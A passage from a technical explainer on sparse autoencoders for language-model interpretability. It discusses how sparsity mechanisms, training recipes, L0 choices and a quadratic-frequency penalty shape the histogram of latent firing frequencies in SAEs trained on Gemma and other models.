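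The benchmark's code also computes the percentage of high-frequency latents. Its L0 and other sparsity measurements use 32,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or about four million tokens, which is ample for dense latents but too few for reliable counts of very rare ones. The paper bases its conclusions on eight other metrics, which is surprising because its introduction lists uninterpretable high-frequency latents among the problems that the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity may miss. Since the SAEs are public, another researcher could draw the missing histograms without training anything.

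Such a study would have to compare SAEs with the same width and L0. At the smallest width and the highest L0 target, the mean firing frequency is 640/4,096, or about 16%, so the average latent would count as dense. At the largest width and lowest target, the mean is 20/65,536, or about 0.03%. Averaging the share of dense latents over the whole collection would mostly measure differences in width and L0. Even at one width, a penalty-based SAE that overshot its target L0 could look denser simply because more of its latents fire per token.

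Balagansky and colleagues instead kept the activation function the same and changed the loss. Their HierarchicalTopK SAE also learns to reconstruct with fewer than k latents. At k = 128, its distribution leaned towards lower frequencies than that of a standard SAE, and more of its latents had high activation values. The researchers suggest that the hierarchical loss encourages latents to be the strongest one on a token.

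If both SAEs have the same width and actually use 128 latents per token, their mean frequencies are equal, so the whole histogram can't have moved to the left. Either some latents must fire more often to make up for those that fire less, or latents that would otherwise be dead must fire occasionally. Changing the reconstruction loss changed the histogram even though the activation function and k stayed the same.

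*Llama Scope* adds frequencies for many SAEs, but they all come from one method. Its histograms also differ from those for Gemma 2 9B in the language model, the L0 and the training data. In addition, *Llama Scope* modifies TopK to take the length of each latent's decoder column into account when ranking latents, so a latent with a long column can fire ahead of one with a larger pre-activation. Any difference between the two sets of histograms could have any of these causes, so we could learn little about JumpReLU or TopK from comparing them.

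### What else differed between the methods?

Within the Gemma 2 9B comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues kept many things equal. All the SAEs had the same learning rate and batch size, and all had converged according to their training curves. But some differences remained:

- The TopK SAEs used AuxK and an approximate ranking that is faster than an exact one.
- The JumpReLU and Gated SAEs raised their penalty gradually over the first 40 million tokens, while TopK has no penalty to raise.
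- Gated SAEs with the modified loss had decoder columns of any length, while all the others had columns of length one.

The researchers tested the first of these. Approximate and exact ranking gave similar reconstructions at a given L0, and AuxK improved them slightly. They didn't report whether the ranking method or AuxK changed the firing frequencies, which could change a lot even if reconstruction barely does.

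The shared settings may also suit some methods better than others. In an initial study, the researchers found that lowering the optimizer's momentum, which reduces the influence of gradients from earlier batches, gave JumpReLU SAEs a slightly better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They used zero momentum in their comparison.

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues found that BatchTopK had the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on Gemma 2 2B at an L0 below 100, followed by TopK and then JumpReLU. In DeepMind's earlier study on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU had matched or slightly beaten TopK. The two studies used different models, layers and learning rates, and DeepMind trained its SAEs on 16 times as many tokens, so we can't tell what reversed the order. But if the recipe can change which method reconstructs better, it could also change which has more dense latents.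 The difference in dense latents between JumpReLU and TopK is the most likely to change, because it was small and didn't appear everywhere. The difference between these two methods and Gated SAEs is probably more reliable, because DeepMind and Anthropic agree on it.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found a similar reversal when measuring how much removing a single latent damages a language model. Across different models and SAE releases, removing TopK latents did more damage than removing JumpReLU latents. But among SAEs with about 18,000 latents each, all trained on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B with the same decoder design, removing JumpReLU latents did more damage. The evidence for the reversal is fairly weak (p = 0.036), and the L0 values of the two groups only roughly overlapped.

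A more persuasive test in the same study compared two sets of JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer, one from independent researchers and one from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's 2024 release. The median damage was 2.06 on a log₂ scale for the first and 0.51 for the second, even though both sets use the same activation function. The study suggests that Gemma Scope's decoder columns of length one may be part of the reason. None of this measures firing frequency, but it shows that a difference between training recipes can look like a difference between sparsity mechanisms.

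### Can a Gated SAE stand in for L1?

The most serious gap is the lack of a plain L1 SAE. Both DeepMind comparisons use Gated SAEs to represent L1, but under the original Gated loss the L1 penalty trains only the gate, not the decoder.

Under the modified loss, the decoder responds to the penalty because it depends on the lengths of the decoder's columns. The decoder also learns to reconstruct from the penalized gate values, as it does in an L1 SAE. That makes the modified version the closer substitute. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that Gated SAEs have fewer dense latents, but they don't distinguish between the two versions. Separate figures would help test whether the penalty prevents dense latents by acting on the encoder or on the decoder.

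Including a plain L1 SAE would also make it matter more what researchers match on. If they matched it with a Gated SAE on reconstruction, the L1 SAE would need about twice as many firings, which would double its mean frequency and move it 0.3 powers of ten to the right on a log axis. If they matched the two on L0, the mean frequencies would be equal, but the L1 SAE would reconstruct worse and many of its firings would probably be very weak. Either comparison would be legitimate, but they could lead to different conclusions about which method's latents fire more often.

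Cunningham and Conerly included standard SAEs in their comparison, but the frequency result that Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite from it concerns only TopK and Gated SAEs. The best available evidence on plain L1 is still Anthropic's earlier experiment, in which L1 SAEs had far fewer high-frequency latents than SAEs with a tanh penalty. There appears to be no published plot comparing the histograms of L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs at the same width and L0.

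## How much do the sparsity level and training recipe matter, beside the mechanism?

Even a plot of all four methods at the same width would have to fix L0 at some value. That value affects both the mean of the histogram and which directions the latents learn, and therefore which tokens they fire on.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed this with artificial data whose true features they knew. Their smallest dataset has five features at right angles to each other. Each is present on 40% of inputs, so an input contains two features on average. One of the five, the shared feature, tends to appear with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the shared feature's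 direction. When the shared feature instead tended to be absent if the others were present, those four latents took on part of its direction with a negative sign.

When too few latents can fire, a latent that is already firing for one feature can reduce the reconstruction error by also representing another feature that is probably present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a simple TopK SAE that if some inputs contain more than k features, the correct directions are not a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so better training wouldn't find them.

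### What a wrong L0 does to firing frequencies

The researchers didn't report firing frequencies, so the effects described here are inferences. Their larger dataset has 50 features and a true L0 of 11. The firing probabilities they list add up to only 9.9, so the actual probabilities were presumably about a tenth higher. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the correct features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong, and those for common features were the worst. At 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

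At an L0 of 5, the latents' frequencies add up to 5, while the features' frequencies add up to 11. The average latent therefore fires on 10% of inputs instead of 22%, and at least 55% of the features' occurrences have no separate latent firing. An example adapted from the researchers' proof suggests which latents lose firings. Suppose feature A is present on 80% of inputs and feature B on 40%, and B never appears without A. Both have a strength of 1 when present, and only one latent can fire per input, with ties going to latent 1.

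| Directions of the two latents | Average error | Latent 1 fires on | Latent 2 fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A; B | 0.40 | 80% | 0% |
| A mixed with some B (weights 0.6 and 0.4); B | 0.15 | 80% | 0% |
| A; A and B combined equally | 0 | 40% | 40% |

The proof keeps latent 2 fixed, so it doesn't cover the last row. The reconstruction in that row is perfect, but the latent for A fires only half as often as A appears. A low L0 can therefore remove dense latents even when the features behind them are common. This may partly explain why the sparsest SAEs on Gemma 2 9B had almost no dense latents.

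At an L0 of 18, an SAE that uses its full budget has at least seven firings per input that match no feature present. If these were spread evenly over the 50 latents, every frequency would rise by 14 percentage points. That would multiply a frequency of 5% by almost four but a frequency of 35% by only 1.4, so the histogram would shift right and narrow on a log axis. But many latents were still correct at this L0, so the extra firings probably fall on the others. If half of the latents were wrong, their frequencies would rise by 28 points on average, and most of them would look dense.

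### The right L0 for a language model

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model's activations, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs. One is the average similarity between an SAE's decoder directions. If many latents contain part of the same common feature, their directions become more alike. On the artificial data, this similarity was lowest at about the true L0. As a separate test, they trained classifiers on more than 100 tasks, allowing each classifier to use only 16 latents.

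For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and the classifiers worked best near that L0. Above it, the curve for one Gemma layer was almost flat. The evidence that L0 can be too low is stronger than the evidence that any exact value is best.

The researchers also found that most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. If an SAE with 32,768 latents should have an L0 of 200, its mean firing frequency should be 0.6%, but at an L0 of 100 it is only 0.3%. Published histograms may therefore be missing half of the firings or more, and common features may account for a large share of the missing ones. The right L0 also depends on width, so 200 isn't a target for every SAE. SAEs with only 25 latents, trained on the 50-feature dataset, had the cleanest directions at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the sum of the firing frequencies of the 25 most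 common features.

### BatchTopK and JumpReLU at high L0

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared BatchTopK and JumpReLU on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens. At low L0, both methods produced SAEs whose decoder directions were too alike, and classifiers using their latents did poorly. At high L0, BatchTopK's decoder directions became more alike again. JumpReLU's did so much less, and its latents worked much better in classifiers.

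In a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 750, most decoder directions had smaller projections on the activations than at an L0 of 200, which suggests cleaner latents, but there was also a separate group of very large projections. The researchers suspect that L0 was too high for some latents and too low for others. With one cutoff for all latents, some would fire too often while others still fired too rarely. JumpReLU can set each latent's threshold separately, so it may keep more latents near the right frequency. If so, the two methods could have the same mean frequency at a high L0, but more of BatchTopK's latents would have the wrong frequency.

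The learned thresholds and biases partly support this explanation. As L0 rises, BatchTopK's cutoff falls, as it must to let more latents fire. JumpReLU's average threshold rises instead, which seems backwards until we include the encoder bias. If w is a latent's encoder row and b its bias, the latent fires when

w·x + b > θ, or equivalently w·x > θ − b

JumpReLU's thresholds θ and biases b both rise with L0, so the effective cutoff θ − b can fall. The thresholds also vary more between latents at high L0, as we would expect if different latents need different cutoffs.

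The same formula shows that BatchTopK can give latents different cutoffs too, through their biases, which vary much more than JumpReLU's. Separate thresholds may therefore be a smaller advantage than they seem. But changing a bias also changes the latent's value whenever it fires, a tradeoff similar to the one in L1 SAEs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate thresholds, because the two methods also used different learning rates and different losses for reviving dead latents.

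### Anthropic's recipe for JumpReLU

The JumpReLU SAEs in that comparison broadly followed a recipe that Anthropic published in January 2025. It differs from Google DeepMind's original in several ways:

| | DeepMind, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a firing | λ | λ tanh(4 × value × decoder column length) |
| What the penalty trains | Thresholds | All the SAE's weights |
| Window for threshold gradients, relative to a typical activation's length | 0.001 | About 0.04 for Gemma 2 2B |
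| Penalty increases over | The first 40 million tokens | The whole of training |
| Extra loss against dead latents | None | A tiny penalty for not firing |

The tanh penalty is close to an L0 penalty for all but the weakest firings. It is 76% of λ for a firing that contributes 0.25 to the reconstruction, and 99.9% for one that contributes 1. But its slope is about 300 times as steep at 0.25 as at 1, so training also pushes the encoder to suppress weak firings, while a latent that fires strongly on many tokens would remain dense. Anthropic's 2024 SAEs with a tanh penalty had many high-frequency latents, but the company published no frequencies for the new recipe.

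The wider window could matter more for rare latents. Anthropic sets the width to 2 after scaling activations to an average length of √n, where n is the number of entries. In Gemma 2 2B, n is 2,304 and √n is 48, so the window is about 40 times as wide as DeepMind's relative to the length of the activations. Anthropic's batches are also eight times as large. By the earlier rough estimate, a latent for a concept on one token in 10,000 would get a threshold update about once every four batches instead of every 1,200. However, the wider window includes tokens further from the threshold, which makes the estimate of the slope less accurate.

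Anthropic also sets the initial firing frequencies, choosing the biases so that each latent fires on a fraction 10,000/M of the data, where M is the number of latents. With 131,072 latents, the histogram starts as a single spike at 7.6%, and L0 starts at 10,000. The penalty then increases until the end of training, pushing the mean frequency down throughout. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed this schedule, raising the penalty over only the first 100 million tokens, so their SAEs spent most of training under a constant penalty.

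The loss against dead latents pushes a latent's pre-activation slightly towards the threshold on every token where the latent doesn't fire. Its coefficient is only 3 × 10⁻⁶, compared with about 20 for the sparsity penalty, so it should hardly affect a latent that fires often, but it may be nearly the only training signal for one that almost never fires. Unlike AuxK, this loss also affects latents that fire rarely but aren't dead. It probably puts a soft lower limit on firing frequencies.

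In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), standard SAEs on Qwen3-8B had almost no dead latents with an auxiliary loss, but between 61% and 83% without it, depending on the layer. At the same L0, if 83% of latents are dead, the live ones fire about six times as often on average, even though the sparsity mechanism is unchanged. However, these SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, and the researchers call the comparison a stress test because the major public recipes they know of include such a loss.

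### Does the penalty find the right L0?

On the 50-feature dataset, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained JumpReLU SAEs with many penalty coefficients. L0 tended to stick near the true value of 11 instead of changing smoothly with the coefficient. Chanin has seen L1 SAEs do this even more consistently on artificial data, but never got DeepMind's original JumpReLU recipe to work there.

A likely reason for the sticking is a gap between noise and signal. If a feature, when present, is nearly always much stronger than the noise, a threshold can move within the gap without changing any firings. Frequencies would then reflect the data more than the choice of λ. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the researchers produced JumpReLU SAEs with a wide range of L0 values, so any such effect in a real model is too weak to determine L0 by itself.

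The sticking also doesn't show that the tanh penalty is what makes Anthropic's recipe work. *SynthSAEBench*, a later benchmark by the same two researchers, uses DeepMind's recipe with different settings and reports good results on artificial data, with few dead latents. Its window has a width of 1 for activations with an average length of 28, a relative width of about 0.036, which is close to Anthropic's 0.04 and far from DeepMind's 0.001. The window's width may therefore explain much of the difference between the two recipes, though nobody appears to have tested it separately.

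### Changing what the SAE has to reconstruct

The reconstruction part of the loss can also change the histogram. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three kinds of SAE with an L0 of 32. The median firing frequency was 0.43% for ordinary TopK SAEs and 1.10% for end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the language model's output. It was 0.24% for gradient SAEs, which choose the k latents partly by how strongly an activation affects that output.

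The gradient SAEs tended to have fewer latents above 1% but more above 10%. JumpReLU and Gated SAEs differ in a similar way, so changing the training objective can produce the same pattern as changing the sparsity mechanism. However, the medians come from a sample of latents. If the sample left out dead latents, that could explain part of the difference.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to protect general concepts. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has to reconstruct the activation several times, using more of its latents each time:

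L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only. One version uses the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. (The full loss also includes AuxK.)

It addresses absorption, in which a specialised latent takes over some of a general latent's firings. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily", because a latent for that name had taken over. The general latent therefore fired less often, although female words were just as common.

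On a test with words' first letters, BatchTopK SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.49 at an L0 of 40, compared with 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs. If a rate of 0.49 meant that a general latent missed 49% of the tokens it should fire on, the latent would fire about half as often as its feature occurs.

In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group of latents can't use a specialised latent from a later group, so the general latent has to keep firing on "Lily". We should expect this to produce more dense latents with clear meanings, such as parts of speech. One public Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a dense latent that seems to respond, rather noisily, to prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. But when two latents fire where one would be enough, the SAE has fewer firings left for everything else. That may be why Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance in the activations at an L0 of 40, while BatchTopK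 SAEs explained 72%.

Bussmann and colleagues also report the L0 of each nested part of a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents. Subtracting each value from the next gives the mean frequency of each group:

| Latents | Firings per token | Mean frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2,304 | 22 | 0.95% |
| 2,305–4,608 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 4,609–9,216 | 2 | 0.04% |
| 9,217–18,432 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 18,433–36,864 | 3 | 0.02% |

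The L0 values are rounded, so the last four rows are approximate. The first group contains 6% of the latents but produces 69% of the firings. This concentration may not be unusual. If the base-10 logarithm of frequency is normally distributed, the most frequent 6% of latents produce about 35% of all firings when the standard deviation is 0.5, and about 78% when it is 1. The nested loss clearly puts frequent latents first, but we would need the histogram of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE to know whether the loss also widens the distribution.

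HierarchicalTopK, the multi-budget method of Balagansky and colleagues, instead rewards latents that can reconstruct much of an activation alone, because the strongest latent on a token is used in all k reconstructions. Such a latent has to match the activation closely, so it probably fires on fewer tokens, which would explain why this loss shifts the distribution towards lower frequencies. Training pushes the first group of latents in a Matryoshka SAE the other way, because they have to be useful on many tokens.

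Balagansky and colleagues also trained SAEs with k = 128 and then kept only the strongest 64 or 32 latents on each token. Going from 128 to 32 divides the mean frequency by four for every method. At 128, the methods had similar numbers of latents that fired less than once in 100,000 tokens, but after the reduction the ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had many more of them than HierarchicalTopK. Many latents in the ordinary SAEs apparently fire almost only when at least 32 others are stronger. Lowering L0 after training can therefore make some latents almost stop firing, instead of shifting the whole histogram to the left.

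### When the true frequencies are known

*SynthSAEBench* compares L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on the same artificial features, but doesn't include plain TopK. Each SAE has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, and L0 ranges from 15 to 45. For L1 and JumpReLU, a controller adjusts the penalty during training until the SAE reaches the target L0.

The benchmark has no frequency histograms, but it measures how well each latent detects its best-matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. Together they determine how far the latent's frequency is from the truth:

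measured frequency = true frequency × recall / precision

On the benchmark, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, so latents fired more often relative to their features. For example, a latent with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.6 fires 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 times as often as its feature appears. Some increase in firing frequency is unavoidable when L0 rises, since the latents' frequencies add up to L0.

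JumpReLU and BatchTopK had almost the same F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at L0 values of 20 and 25. They were also close in reconstruction and in recovering the features' directions. These two mechanisms may have similar firing frequencies when L0 is well chosen, but an average score could still hide differences among a few dense latents.

L1 SAEs did poorly on all the main measures in a variant with a deeper hierarchy of features. But they recovered the features' directions best when the features' strengths varied widely. F1 scores still fell for every method in that case, because weak occurrences were hard to tell from noise. A latent can therefore have the right direction and still fire at the wrong frequency.

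Dead latents are also easier to interpret when the feature frequencies are known. They were not a problem for L1 SAEs as long as the penalty increased gradually. BatchTopK SAEs had more dead latents at an L0 of 15, even with AuxK, and Matryoshka SAEs had more still. The rarest feature should appear about 500 times in the million samples used to count dead latents, so rare features can't explain why those latents never fired.

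Classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels had an average precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.97 for the 4,096 most common features. By the formula above, their measured frequencies would typically be within a few percent of the true ones. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for the classifiers. The activations therefore contain enough information to measure these frequencies accurately, but none of the SAEs recovered all of it.

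## Can a penalty on frequency reshape the histogram, and at what cost?

A frequency penalty changes firing frequencies deliberately, whereas sparsity mechanisms, training recipes and reconstruction losses change them as a side effect. Smith and colleagues proposed one for JumpReLU SAEs in their March 2025 research notes, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They wanted to remove dense latents, many of which seemed uninterpretable, without disturbing the rest of the histogram.

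### A price that rises with frequency

Averaged over a batch, an ordinary L0 penalty costs λpᵢ for a latent that fires on a fraction pᵢ of the tokens. The quadratic-frequency penalty is

λ Σᵢ pᵢ (1 + pᵢ/ω)

where ω is a frequency that the researcher chooses. The 1 in the brackets gives the ordinary L0 penalty, and pᵢ/ω is a surcharge. With ω = 0.1, the surcharge is 1% for a latent that fires on one token in a thousand, 100% for one that fires on a tenth of all tokens, and 500% for one that fires on half of them.

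Training depends on the slope of the penalty, λ(1 + 2p/ω), which is how much one more firing adds to the penalty. The factor of 2 arises because an extra firing also raises the penalty on each of the latent's other firings.

| Firing frequency | Cost of one more firing, ω = 0.1 | Cost of one more firing, ω = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.02λ | 1.2λ |
| 1% | 1.2λ | 3λ |
| 10% | 3λ | 21λ |
| 50% | 11λ | 101λ |

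As with their original JumpReLU SAEs, the researchers let the penalty train only the thresholds. With a perfect encoder, an L0 penalty moves a latent's threshold to the point where θ² = λ. With the new penalty, that point becomes

θ² = λ(1 + 2p/ω)

A higher threshold lowers the firing frequency p, which lowers the penalty, so threshold and frequency settle together. In an invented example with λ = 0.04, one direction is present on every token, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second direction has the same spread of strengths but is present on only one token in a thousand.

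| Penalty | Common direction: threshold | Common direction: frequency | Common direction: error left | Rare direction: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0.20 | 80% | 1% | 0.080% |
| Quadratic, ω = 0.1 | 0.60 | 40% | 22% | 0.080% |
| Quadratic, ω = 0.01 | 0.90 | 10% | 74% | 0.078% |

The penalty hardly changes the rare latent, as intended. The common latent loses its weaker firings, so it contributes much less to the reconstruction. With ω = 0.01, its frequency falls just below the usual cutoff for a dense latent, but about three quarters of the squared error along its direction remains. That error stays in the reconstruction unless other latents learn to reduce it, and much of the dispute about the penalty is over which latents would do so.

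### Why not just square the frequency?

A simpler penalty would be λ Σᵢ pᵢ², which has no ω to choose. Smith and colleagues considered it and explain in a footnote why they didn't use it. The average of the squared frequencies equals

(mean frequency)² + variance of the frequencies

Width and L0 fix the mean, so for a given width and L0, this penalty can fall only if the variance does.

This penalty pulls both ends of the histogram toward its mean. One more firing adds 2λp to the penalty, where p is the latent's firing frequency, so a firing adds a hundredth as much for a latent at 0.1% as for one at 10%. Rare latents can fire on doubtful tokens with almost no penalty, so their thresholds fall while those of frequent latents rise. The quadratic-frequency penalty instead adds at least λ for every firing, which discourages rare latents from firing on doubtful tokens.

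The quadratic-frequency penalty is the sum of an L0 penalty and a squared-frequency penalty, with ω setting their relative weight. It reduces to the L0 penalty when ω is very large and is nearly a pure squared-frequency penalty when ω is very small and λ is reduced to match. We should therefore expect ω = 0.01 to distort the rest of the histogram more than ω = 0.1, which is consistent with the experiment.

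### What happened on Gemma 2

Smith and colleagues compared JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They also trained JumpReLU SAEs with the new penalty, using ω = 0.1 and ω = 0.01. All the SAEs had 131,072 latents.

The penalty largely eliminated latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. It had no noticeable effect on the shape of the rest of the histogram, particularly with ω = 0.1. The other latents may still have fired more often, because if two SAEs have the same L0, other latents must make up any firings that the dense ones lose. Suppose L0 is 100 and 78 dense latents each fire on 20% of tokens, which accounts for 15.6 of the 100 firings per token. If the dense latents disappeared, the others would have to fire about 18% more often. On a log axis, that is a shift of only 0.07 powers of ten, which is easy to miss.

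Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with a standard JumpReLU SAE, which the researchers expected because the new penalty no longer targets L0 alone. The new SAEs still compared favorably with TopK and Gated SAEs. They had almost no dense latents and reconstructed better than Gated SAEs, which counts against the same team's earlier suggestion that Gated SAEs might be close to the best reconstruction possible without dense latents.

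The small loss also suggests that other latents now reconstruct much of what the dense latents did. In the invented example, most of the error remains when a latent keeps only its strongest firings. If nothing had replaced the missing firings on Gemma, reconstruction should have worsened more, unless the dense latents had contributed little to it.

### Scoring firings instead of latents

The researchers also wanted to know whether the new SAEs were easier to interpret. They used an auto-interp score, which works as follows:

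1. A language model sees passages on which a latent fires strongly, passages from each level of its activation range, and some on which it doesn't fire.
2. The model writes an explanation of what makes the latent fire.
3. It then receives unlabelled passages and estimates the latent's highest activation in each one.
4. The score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values.

The usual practice is to average this score over latents, which gives a dense latent no more weight than one that fires once in a million tokens. Smith and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case. In an imaginary SAE, nearly all latents respond to specific pairs of adjacent tokens, and the small remainder reconstruct the whole activation between them. The average score would be excellent, although the latents doing the real work would be unreadable. Their frequency-weighted average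 avoids this problem. It is

Σᵢ pᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of latent i. The denominator is just L0.

Suppose an SAE has an L0 of 100 and 131,072 latents, of which 78 fire on half of all tokens and have a score of 0.2. The rest have a score of 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.7996, so the dense latents barely affect it. The average weighted by firing frequency is 0.57, because the dense latents produce 39% of the firings.

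On Gemma, Gated and TopK SAEs were only slightly ahead of the JumpReLU variants in the ordinary average. In the weighted average, the quadratic-frequency SAEs tended to beat standard JumpReLU SAEs, though apparently not Gated SAEs at low L0. Scores generally fell as L0 rose, but those of the quadratic-frequency SAEs started to rise again at high L0. The researchers had no good explanation for this and didn't investigate further. At every sparsity level, the SAEs with ω = 0.01 still had some interpretable frequent latents.

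The scoring method may itself give dense latents lower scores. If a latent fires independently on 10% of tokens, only about 3% of 32-token passages contain no firing, and at 50% there are practically no such passages. The model that writes the explanation then has few examples of when the latent is silent, and those are unusual. A latent could therefore get a better score simply because it fires less often. This complicates any comparison between SAEs with very different right tails, though it doesn't make frequency weighting a bad idea.

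### Does the penalty merely split dense latents?

Smith and colleagues admit that splitting dense latents into equally uninterpretable ones would be "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". The formula certainly rewards it. With ω = 0.1, and counting in units of λ, a latent that fires on half of all tokens costs

0.5 × (1 + 0.5/0.1) = 3.0

Ten latents that take turns, each firing on 5% of tokens, produce the same number of firings for

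10 × 0.05 × (1 + 0.05/0.1) = 0.75

An L0 penalty would be 0.5 in both cases. Splitting a latent into two lowers the frequency penalty to 1.75 and splitting it into five lowers it to 1.0, so the first few splits give most of the reduction. Splitting 78 dense latents into ten each would add only 702 latents, or 0.5% of the width.

However, ten latents with the same encoder weights would mostly fire together. They would divide the tokens between them only if their encoder weights also responded to something else, such as whether the text is code or conversation. The new latents would then carry some information that the original latent didn't, although a person might still find them unreadable.

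This resembles absorption, as when the latent for "Lily" fired in place of the general latent for female words. The quadratic-frequency penalty probably encourages it, because if the general latent fires on 10% of tokens and ω = 0.1, each token on which it stops firing lowers the penalty by 3λ, compared with λ under an L0 penalty.

Nobody appears to have tested for splitting directly, and the indirect evidence is mixed. If 78 latents that fire on 20% of tokens had each split into ten, the 780 new latents would each fire on around 2% of tokens. They would form a shoulder like the one in Gated SAEs, but the researchers saw no noticeable change in that part of the histogram. A much finer split would be harder to rule out. The 78 latents account for 15.6 firings per token, which would take 15,600 latents if each fired on 0.1% of tokens. Those latents would make up about 12% of the SAE's width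 and, on a log axis, would blend into the main body of the histogram.

The quadratic-frequency SAEs tended to get higher weighted scores than standard JumpReLU SAEs, and splitting latents into equally uninterpretable pieces is not enough to explain this. If one latent with a score of 0.2 splits into ten that also score 0.2, and the total number of firings stays the same, the weighted average doesn't change. But splitting could raise the average if rarer latents score better merely because the test is easier for them. Raising a threshold could also increase it, because that removes weak firings, which are probably the hardest to explain.

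### An objection from a reader

In the comments on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the notes that describes the penalty, a reader wrote that the method didn't seem principled. Dense latents might be the axes of a subspace that the model uses on most tokens, or parts of a common feature with several dimensions. Such latents would fire often and look uninterpretable one at a time. Breaking them up would then move the SAE further from the model's real features, even if the interpretability scores improved. (There is some support for this picture. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, SAEs trained from different random starts find the same dense subspace but different latents within it.)

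The reader's more general complaint was that the penalty has no mathematical justification. They asked why the spread of the frequencies should matter, and not only their mean. The ordinary sparsity loss at least relates to description length, the amount of information needed to write the activations down.

One of the researchers called it "pretty plausible" that something pathological was happening. The researcher said the team was sharing an interesting idea, not a method it was confident in, and would probably have checked it more thoroughly if it were still working on SAEs. Another reply agreed that the penalty might target the wrong thing but defended ad hoc training methods, arguing that they have a long record of success in machine learning, provided that the evaluation measures what researchers care about. The reader accepted the principle but doubted that auto-interp scores meet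 that condition.

The reader's point about description length is stronger than the exchange suggests, because description length favors the opposite of what the penalty favors. To record whether a latent with frequency p fires on each token, an efficient code needs on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. That is 1 bit for the latent that fires on half of all tokens, but 2.9 bits in total for the ten latents that each fire on 5% (or 2.7 if the code makes use of the fact that they never fire together). This leaves out the cost of recording the latents' values. Splitting therefore makes the description longer, L0 treats both versions as equal, and the frequency penalty makes the split version four times cheaper. Anyone who wants SAEs to give the shortest description of a model's activations has a reason to avoid the penalty. But a short description isn't necessarily a readable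 one, and the penalty was an attempt to improve readability.

The researchers had similar doubts, saying in their conclusions that some dense latents may be legitimate and others pathological, in which case a penalty on frequency alone can't separate the two. They also had not tested the new SAEs on practical tasks, such as steering a model's behavior or detecting concepts in its activations.

### Gemma Scope 2

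Despite these doubts, Google DeepMind used a version of the idea in Gemma Scope 2, its December 2025 collection of SAEs and related tools for the Gemma 3 models. The collection covers every layer of models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, so researchers are likely to read many firing frequencies from it.

McDougall and colleagues changed how the penalty works. In March, the quadratic-frequency penalty had replaced the L0 penalty. In Gemma Scope 2, the main penalty pulls the active count towards a target L*:

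λ (2/L*) (‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)²

A secondary penalty then acts on high-frequency latents. The technical paper doesn't give its formula or its strength.

The slope of the main penalty is 4λ(‖f(x)‖₀ − L*)/L*. One more firing costs nothing at the target and λ when the count is 25% too high, and below the target it lowers the penalty. If the researchers applied the formula to each token, as it is written, its average is

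λ (2/L*) [ (L0 − L*)² + variance of the active counts ]

so it also discourages differences in active count between tokens, which brings the SAE a little closer to TopK. If they applied it to the batch average, the second term disappears. The paper describes the aim as a specific expected sparsity, which fits the batch average better.

McDougall and colleagues measured firing frequencies over 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 51 million tokens. With an "aggressive version" of the frequency penalty, no latent in their residual stream SAEs fired on more than 10% of tokens. By contrast, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that in a typical JumpReLU SAE from several other collections, the most frequent latent fires on practically every input.

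Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that all the models in the release used a frequency penalty, and that it prevented high-frequency features from forming. So the missing right tail comes from training and is no evidence that Gemma 3 lacks common features. Likewise, a difference in dense latents between these SAEs and the first Gemma Scope, which had no such penalty, doesn't show that Gemma 3 represents things differently from Gemma 2.

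The frequencies of the remaining latents also need careful interpretation. If a concept is present on 30% of tokens and no latent can fire on more than 10%, any single latent for that concept misses at least two thirds of its occurrences. Several latents may share the concept, or one may respond only to its strongest instances. A latent that fires on 8% of tokens in this release could therefore represent a concept present on 8% of tokens or part of a much more common one. The problem should be smaller for rare latents, assuming the secondary penalty is weak at low frequencies, as the one from March was.

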